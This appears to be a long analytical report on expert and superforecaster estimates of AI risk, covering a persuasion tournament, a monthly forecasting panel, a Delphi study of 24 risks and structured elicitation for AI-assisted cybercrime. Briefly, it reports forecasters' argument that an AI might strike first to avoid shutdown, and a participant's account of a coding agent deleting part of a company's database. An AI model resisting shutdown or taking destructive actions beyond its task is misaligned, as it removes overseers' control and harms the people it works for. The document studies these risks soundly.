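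The written rationales help explain why. Sceptics argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard, since millions live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. They also expected governments to regulate dangerous systems and people to keep them away from critical infrastructure. Worried participants replied that AI could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, that it might strike first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once. The point about remote populations is a good argument against literal extinction, but it doesn't rule out permanent disempowerment or a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

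### Why debate moved so little

In their private forecasts, superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and AI experts at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and from a factor of 12 to a factor of 8. It narrowed only because the experts lowered their forecasts, as the superforecasters moved slightly away from them.

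Some of the fall in the experts' median forecast may have come from people dropping out rather than changing their minds. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed to the dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Suppose ten experts begin, five at 9% and five at 3%, so that the median is 6%. If three of those at 9% leave, the median falls to 3%. Karger thought that most of those who left would not have changed their forecasts anyway, but he agreed that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He also suggested that growing public attention to AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts.

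Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They think participants may have searched for evidence that confirmed their views, because a forecast about the distant future was unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. But this pattern fits a sincere theory about the future about as well as it fits motivated reasoning, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

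A simpler explanation is the quality of the debate. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some, an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. The expert was deferring to an authority the superforecaster didn't accept, and neither gave an argument about AI.

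The format also made disagreements harder to resolve. Participants wrote comments on an online platform, often about many subjects at once. One recalled working with about a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. So the failure to converge is weaker evidence that either side's arguments are unpersuasive than it would be after long one-on-one conversations.

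### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics concluded that the tournament had partly compared effective altruists with everyone else. The institute recruited experts by contacting laboratories, universities and think tanks and by asking its professional networks to share the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this produced a convenience sample, which had a larger share of effective altruists and was probably younger than the word "expert" suggests.

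The criticism is fair, so nobody should quote 3% as the view of AI experts in general. But the AI Impacts surveys, which invited authors from conference lists, found a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That question covered more outcomes, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. Still, estimates of a few per cent are common among researchers who weren't recruited through effective altruist networks.

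Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' true median is below 0.38%. Some very worried experts may also have preferred to work on reducing the risks rather than take part, which would make the 3% too low. A more representative sample could therefore have shown an even wider gap.

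### The first 38 outcomes

In September 2025 the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. The tournament had included 172 questions, counting each date separately. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain.

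Both groups had expected too little from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), these are the average probabilities they had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
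| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave between two and four times as much probability to each of the four outcomes. The same advances in language models drove all four, so the questions are far from independent, and the evidence for the experts is closer to the two to one or four to one from a single question. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

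The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate technology. Their record may therefore reflect how much change they expect in general as much as how well they understand a field.

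Two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, beat most of the participants, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The participants still had real skill. They did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Counting every forecaster equally produced the largest gain in accuracy. On these questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, several times the difference between the groups.

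The scores also allowed the institute to check whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. They were neither. Correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This limits what weighting by accuracy could achieve. If person i has forecast $p_i$ and weight $w_i$, the weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum w_i p_i}{\sum w_i} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,p)}{\bar w},$$

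where $\bar p$ is the ordinary mean. If accurate people are no more or less worried than others, the covariance is zero and the weights leave the mean unchanged.

But a correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for some of each person's score, and this noise can hide a real correlation. The questions may also have been poor tests. Before the outcomes were known, Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run predictions were nearly the same, so the outcomes could provide little evidence for one group over the other.

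### A panel that answers every month

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel that produced the misreported scenario question, surveys the same people each time, without the debate. When the institute published the first results in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to run the panel for three years and use the outcomes to find out who forecasts well. For now, it still gives each expert equal weight in its headline figures.

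Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers at first. Superforecasters predicted less AI progress than experts in 26% of the comparisons between the groups and more in 4%, with no statistically significant difference in the rest. Economists and people in the AI industry didn't differ systematically either.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted how well AI systems would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved one each, but not always the same one, so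 together they had solved three. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but the forecast for 2030 was still far too low.

By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May that repeated a question asked the previous summer. The answers used a ten-level scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, an increase almost twice as large. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

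On some questions superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts, contrary to the usual picture of superforecasters as the more cautious group. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success by 2030 on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100, experts gave a median of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

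Forecasts about mathematics can also be tested. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of questions that carry a million-dollar reward. A proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents had given a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing problem of this kind by 2050, and the same chance that it could produce theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal by 2045.

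| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | AI can solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 50% chance by 2050 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI, November 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI substantially assists in solving a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | The same proof |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
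| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest task AI completes with 80% success, in human working time | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

An early success doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, since the event did happen before 2040. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply about a 7% chance by November 2026, and the AI Impacts median would imply about 8% over the three years after that survey. On the same assumption, the most optimistic quarter of LEAP experts, who gave at least 81% by 2040, would have given at least 12% by November 2026. The most pessimistic quarter, who gave 30% or less, would have given no more than 3%. The proof therefore favours the optimists by roughly four to one or more. That is useful evidence, but a single event can't establish that someone is a good forecaster.

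Forecasters who expect fast progress have sometimes been fairly accurate. The research group Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on a test of practical programming, where the result was 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where it was 82%. But they predicted that annualised revenue for three leading AI companies would be $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

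Within this group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the group's success with test scores does not show that worried people understand AI better. The group may have forecast the scores well because its members follow AI closely, which people can do whatever they think about catastrophe.

### Does a short record carry over to catastrophe?

The best argument for weighting views by track record is that a track record doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the arguments. Good forecasters also have habits that should help with any question, such as revising their views when facts change and distinguishing a 10% chance from a 1% chance. Forecasts of catastrophe depend partly on forecasts of capability. If superforecasters thought extinction unlikely because they expected AI to advance slowly, the fact that they underestimated its progress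 in mathematics and coding is a reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 0.225% chance, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Even if recent progress made AGI by 2070 certain, correcting their timetable would raise their estimate only to roughly 1%, half the 2% that experts gave without assuming AGI by then. The superforecasters' accuracy in forecasting benchmarks can't show whether the 1% is right, because that depends on whether people could control such systems and how governments would respond.

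The two figures are also hard to reconcile. For one person, the overall chance of extinction must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if it arrives. An overall chance of 0.225% and a conditional chance of 1% therefore imply that AGI by 2070 is less than 23% likely, yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. The definitions differed, and group medians need not satisfy this constraint even if each person's forecasts do. But some superforecasters may not have worked out what their views on capability implied for risk. If so, their skill on separate short-run questions had not given them a consistent view of the long run.

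Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, make a more basic objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of many similar drivers. Human extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases, so they think a probability for it lacks a comparable foundation. The tournament's results fit this objection, since the two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, for which past frequencies are available, but differed eightfold about AI.

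Forecasts of small probabilities are also nearly impossible to score. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%, which would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. Reaching 14 to 1 would take about 100 independent questions with the same two forecasts and no disasters. Forecasters who routinely say 1% when the true probability is one in 10,000 can therefore keep an excellent record for years.

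Judging forecasters by their record in ordinary years may even reward the wrong habit, which is expecting little to change. The formula that predicts no change outscored most of the tournament's participants, but it would put the chance of human extinction at zero because extinction has never happened. That estimate is not evidence that extinction is impossible, and the same caution applies to people who scored well by expecting things to stay much as they were. Phil Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, had doubted that forecasts of more distant events would be much use.

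As a substitute for a long-run forecasting record, the institute scored participants on how well they predicted other people's answers. Those who did this best were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, put it at 0.24%. Superforecasters scored higher overall than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. Both groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Skill at predicting what a small community thinks has no obvious connection to knowing what AI will do.

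The missing base rate is a reason to doubt confident low estimates as well as high ones. Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or too low. The public's shift from 5% to 1 in 15 million shows how much the form of a question can change the answers of people who gave similar numbers. Karger hopes to study forecasting skill on a series of increasingly hard questions, from deaths by lightning this year, which have a known rate, to deaths by lightning in 50 years, which have a less reliable one. Forecasters' records might deserve some weight on the hardest questions if skill declines gradually along the series, but they would deserve very little if it collapses as soon as the old rates stop applying.

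Until then, the forecasts are most useful for checking whether a decision depends on whom one trusts. Matt Clancy did this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) when examining whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of new biological technologies. Clancy calls the tournament the gold standard for estimates of those dangers, but accepts that it may be wrong. The answer changes a good deal depending on which group's forecasts are used. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, nobody has to choose between the groups.

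The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Neither answer would be much evidence about extinction unless people's estimates of that risk depend on it. The institute's follow-up project looked for questions whose answers would change those estimates.

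## A Delphi study: 272 experts rank 24 AI risks

The Delphi method lets experts exchange reasons without debating each other. They answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers, usually over several rounds.

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), the journal article that later described the exercise, gave the aim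 as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The answers did converge, but nobody could check whether they had moved closer to the truth.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains the purpose of each part of the procedure. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, since those who talk most in a meeting tend to sway it whether or not they know most. Controlled feedback removes talk that has little to do with the problem. Taking the median as the group's answer lets the group finish without anyone having to give in. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which people whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's were invited to defend or reconsider them. This may bring out a good argument that the others had missed, but it also asks more of people who disagree with the group than of those who agree.

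### Does agreement bring accuracy?

In 1968 Dalkey tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered around 300 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds they usually saw only the group's median and the range of the middle half of answers. Their answers moved strongly towards the middle. The median became more accurate more often than not, but the improvement was small.

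A person with a wild guess can improve just by moving towards the median, without learning anything about telephones. The accuracy of the median itself is a better test of learning, because conformity alone can't improve it. When members move towards the median, it stays where it was unless someone crosses it or the person in the middle moves. Dalkey also found that the size of people's revisions depended on how far their answers were from both the group's median and the true answer. Conformity explains the effect of distance from the median, but the effect of distance from the true answer suggests that knowledge mattered too, perhaps because people who knew more were more willing to keep their answers.

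Talking face to face did not work better. In one experiment with two groups of five, questionnaires gave the more accurate answer to 13 of 20 questions and discussion gave the more accurate answer to the other seven, a difference that chance could explain. In another, 23 people saw the group's figures and revised their answers, which improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. They then talked in groups of two or three, and the median improved on nine questions and worsened on eight.

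The errors also tended to be larger on questions where the first answers were more spread out, so agreement among people who haven't seen each other's answers is some evidence of accuracy. Agreement after feedback is weaker evidence, because feedback narrowed the spread a lot but reduced the error only a little.

In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". Dalkey's results support a modest benefit on factual questions, but they come from students guessing almanac figures, which is very different from experts estimating risks that have no track record.

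### Three rounds in three months

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest Delphi study of AI risk so far. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or AI policy, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team found them through its own database, participants' referrals, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Of the 826 people it invited through the database and referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

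These experts are a different population from the conference authors AI Impacts surveys. People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated are less likely to spend years working on them or to nominate themselves for a study of them. Only nine participants worked at a company developing the most advanced AI.

The team asked about 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario in which organisations and governments make cost-effective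 efforts to reduce them.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October, participants saw histograms of the group's ratings along with anonymous comments and summaries of them, some generated by AI, and could change their answers. The November round repeated this with October's results. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The team pre-filled each person's previous answers, which saved time but made keeping a rating easier than changing it.

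For each risk, the study pooled the ratings by headcount, calculating the group's probability for each level of severity as the mean of its members' probabilities. The comments could affect this figure only by persuading people to change their ratings.

Saeri and colleagues also tested for consensus, which they defined as at least 90% of answers being within one point of the median and more than 60% being exactly on it. (Their supplement gives the second threshold as 50%.) They applied this test to five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. When the median vulnerability rating for a group such as AI users or developers was "extremely vulnerable", the ratings passed 81% of the time, compared with 14% when the median was "moderately vulnerable". The test probably explains part of this gap. A median of 5 requires at least half of the answers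 to be 5, which comes close to meeting the second condition, while a median of 3 can occur even when few people choose 3.

The severity ratings had no consensus test. The study's best-known figures are therefore averages, and experts may have disagreed strongly about them.

### The estimates and the spread behind them

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity across all five levels:

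| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Under 10% |

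"Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, accident or the AI's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the first three in the table. All 24 stayed at 5% or higher. Many arguments about existential catastrophe centre on AI pursuing its own goals. The estimate for that risk fell eight percentage points to 9%.

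The intervals are too wide to put the five risks in a reliable order. They show how much each average might change with another panel of the same kind, and the range of individual opinion was much wider. If 120 people rated dangerous capabilities, the interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{120}\times\frac{26.4-16.9}{2\times1.96}\approx 27$$

percentage points. That is larger than the average itself, even though no answer could be below zero. Many experts must have given low probabilities and some very high ones, so the typical answer was probably well below 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts diverged sharply on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes.

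The effect of mitigations is even harder to interpret. The team described the mitigation scenario only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another strict regulation. The same people also rated both scenarios, and anyone who believes mitigations help at all has to give a lower number for the scenario that includes them. One participant who had lowered an estimate by about five points wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

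### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs at least $100 billion, or causes comparable harm in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. The first two thresholds equate one death with a loss of $100,000.

One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even in a future that was going well overall. Others divided the threshold by five and wrote that cyberattacks and AI-assisted scams already cause more than the resulting $20 billion of damage a year. On their reading, the catastrophe is under way and the only uncertainty is whether it will continue. Someone thinking about a million deaths would give a much lower number, and the average combines both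 answers.

The financial scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The team originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after test participants said it was too low. "Severe" still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and one participant asked which level to choose for such a loss.

It is also hard to decide how much of the harm is due to AI. When Slattery (2026) announced the results online in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If cybercrime would have cost $100 billion without AI, we learn little about the damage AI adds from a high probability that AI-assisted cybercrime will cost that much. The experts were not asked to make this comparison.

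In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than about 800 million deaths. The Delphi panel's threshold was about 1 million deaths, and an outcome could also qualify without killing anyone. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, about 60 times the AI experts' figure and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'.

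The different death thresholds could account for the whole gap between the two groups of experts. If the probability of a disaster fell by a factor of four each time its death toll rose tenfold, raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million would reduce 21.5% to about 0.4%, close to the tournament experts' answer. Matching the superforecasters' answer would require a factor of about 14. Neither study measured the true factor, so the gap doesn't show which group was more worried.

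The low threshold also affects the study's policy conclusion. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, citing US guidelines on dam safety. That argument is convincing if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less so if it is financial losses spread across the world economy over five years, which may come with larger gains. Separate probabilities for deaths, financial losses and political harm would have let readers judge each against a suitable standard.

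### What worried the experts most

The team also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each one. Even the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as that, so the panel had no shared list of priorities.

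Some risks ranked very differently by severity than as concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Competitive dynamics was among the five most severe risks but not the five most common concerns.

The two rankings came from different people, because everyone could choose any risk as a top concern but only people who claimed knowledge of a risk rated its severity. If specialists in a small field all think their subject is extremely dangerous, it will rank high by severity but still receive few votes. For example, if all 34 people who claimed knowledge of environmental harm had chosen it as a top concern, they would have made up only 12.5% of the 272 experts.

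The questions also differed. A risk such as overreliance may be worrying because it is already harming many people, even if it is unlikely to kill a million. Experts may also have worried about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well, such as weaker social ties. Competitive dynamics mostly causes harm by making other dangers worse. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery, a member of the core research team, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Someone who fears an arms race may therefore have voted for weapons instead.

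### The chance of at least one catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude from 18 risks of at least 10% each that some catastrophe is nearly certain. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 85\%.$$

If the events all tended to happen together, the chance of at least one happening could be as low as 21.5%, the probability of the likeliest one. The events can't all be mutually exclusive, because 18 probabilities of at least 10% add up to at least 180%.

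The definitions make a large overlap likely. Suppose a company rushes to release a model before its competitors, regulators fail to stop it, and a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen. That one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Estimating that chance would have taken one more question and, because different people rated each risk, a panel willing to judge all 24.

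### Did the experts learn from each other?

Saeri and colleagues describe Delphi as a way for experts to learn from each other's reasoning while limiting conformity. But they give no figure for how far ratings moved between rounds, so their main evidence of learning is the participants' comments.

Some comments show participants responding to arguments. One raised the vulnerability rating for education from "minimally" to "highly" after agreeing with other experts' comments, explaining that students, teachers and administrators now all use AI tools. Another objected to a claim in an AI-generated summary that AI has no goals of its own, citing a coding agent that had reportedly deleted part of a company's database while working through its own checklist. The participant argued that this conflicts with human goals whether or not the AI has goals in the human sense. Others, including one who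 wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating", declined to change their ratings.

The team chose these excerpts partly for being clear and concrete, and someone who changed a rating to fit in would be unlikely to say so. The excerpts therefore show that learning happened, but not how often. The wide spread in the final severity estimates is better evidence against strong conformity, since the experts still disagreed after three rounds of feedback. But the pre-filled answers may have preserved that disagreement by encouraging people to leave their ratings unchanged.

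Conformity would also affect this study differently from Dalkey's, because its severity results are means. Take the five experts from the start of this report, who put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. If each moves halfway to the median of 5%, the median doesn't change, but the mean falls from 13.2% to 9.1%. A reader might think the mean fell because the experts had heard reassuring arguments.

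A randomised experiment could separate the explanations. Some participants would see only the histograms, others only the comments, others both, and a last group would answer again without seeing either. Movement towards the middle among people who saw only histograms would point to conformity, though deferring to the group can be reasonable when its members know something you don't. Extra movement among people who read the comments would show that the reasons had an effect, but not that they were good. We won't know how accurate most of the forecasts are until 2030.

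The comments also helped identify bad questions. Experts gave low ratings to the risk that people will mistreat AI systems capable of suffering. The ratings alone would not have shown that some experts were thinking of harm to the systems and others of harm to humans, but the comments did. The severity scale covered only harm to humans. The team left this risk out of its charts and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

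The comments also showed why experts disagreed about responsibility. One participant rated governments "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, comparing them to judges, who don't commit the crimes they punish. Others gave governments a high rating because only they can force companies to act. The two sides may agree about what governments should do and disagree only about the word "responsible", in which case more rounds of ratings would not have resolved the difference.

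### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a version of the Delphi method, the Policy Delphi, for questions like these, where values matter and no answer is simply correct. It aims to bring out the full range of positions and the assumptions behind them rather than to produce agreement, though agreement is welcome.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to study the future of AI regulation in Europe. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, and 12 people answered both. Participants rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, such as new citizens' panels on AI, and explained their answers in writing. The team used the first round to find the subjects experts disagreed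 about most, then asked about specific policies in the second.

Unlike a typical Delphi study, this one let new people join in the second round, showed participants only general findings from the first, and didn't ask them to revise their earlier answers. These changes brought in more views and avoided pressure to conform. But experts never had to answer each other's arguments in detail, so the study can't show which disagreements would have remained after a fuller exchange. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so some positions may be missing.

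The study asked separately about what is likely and what is desirable. Experts considered some of the most desirable policies, including more citizen participation, less likely to happen, which a single rating would have hidden. They also largely agreed that whether European AI law stays useful as the technology changes will depend more on how well authorities enforce it than on its scope or technical details. Two experts who expect different levels of enforcement could therefore support the same law but give very different estimates of the remaining risk.

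## Structured elicitation: risk models, test questions and scored reasons

In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, one expert was thinking of a million deaths and another of $100 billion in losses, so an average of their answers means little. Structured expert elicitation tries to prevent this with a fixed procedure that includes defining the quantities to estimate, giving experts some training, and choosing in advance how to pool their answers. US nuclear regulators used it in a 1990 assessment of five power plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities. Some of the most detailed elicitation work on AI risk comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and it mostly concerns cybercrime.

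### Splitting a risk into parts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin with a specific scenario: a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack. They then split the expected yearly harm into four factors:

$$\text{harm per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}.$$

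AI could bring in new attackers, let each one attack more often, help more attacks succeed or make each success more damaging. Someone who has to estimate "the risk from AI-assisted ransomware" in one go must guess all four factors and multiply them in their head.

The probability of success splits further into a probability for each step an attacker has to complete. Experts estimate each one assuming the attacker has completed the previous step, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

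Splitting an estimate into steps can also make the total worse. A security expert may know roughly how often intruders get into small firms without knowing how often each route works, and any list of routes will leave some out. Experts may also picture a different attack at each step, and then the product of their estimates doesn't describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

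The next step is to estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics and case reports. Nobody has measured how a given AI system changes these factors, so the experts estimate the change indirectly. They suppose that a certain task in a hacking benchmark is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, then estimate what a factor's value would be for criminals who use that AI. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating test scores to risk.

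### Four numbers and a discussion

The experts answer through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a modified Delphi method. Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses the answers, everyone answers again alone, and the organisers pool the second answers. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think critically about their own answers, not to produce consensus.

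Each answer consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the first two. People asked directly for a 90% interval tend to make it too narrow, so here experts choose bounds that seem natural and then state their confidence in them. Suppose an expert gives bounds of 30% and 60%, a best guess of 40%, and 70% confidence. A common adjustment stretches each side of the interval by 90/70, giving a 90% interval of about 27% to 66%. SaferAI instead fits a smooth curve to the four numbers.

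A pilot run shows that the discussion can change experts' answers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked seven cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware, given a 25% chance without AI. The experts worked in two groups with the same materials, and two were later excluded because they had misunderstood the question. When asked about an AI that could solve a hacking exercise that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining experts in Group A ended at 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in Group B both ended at 33%.

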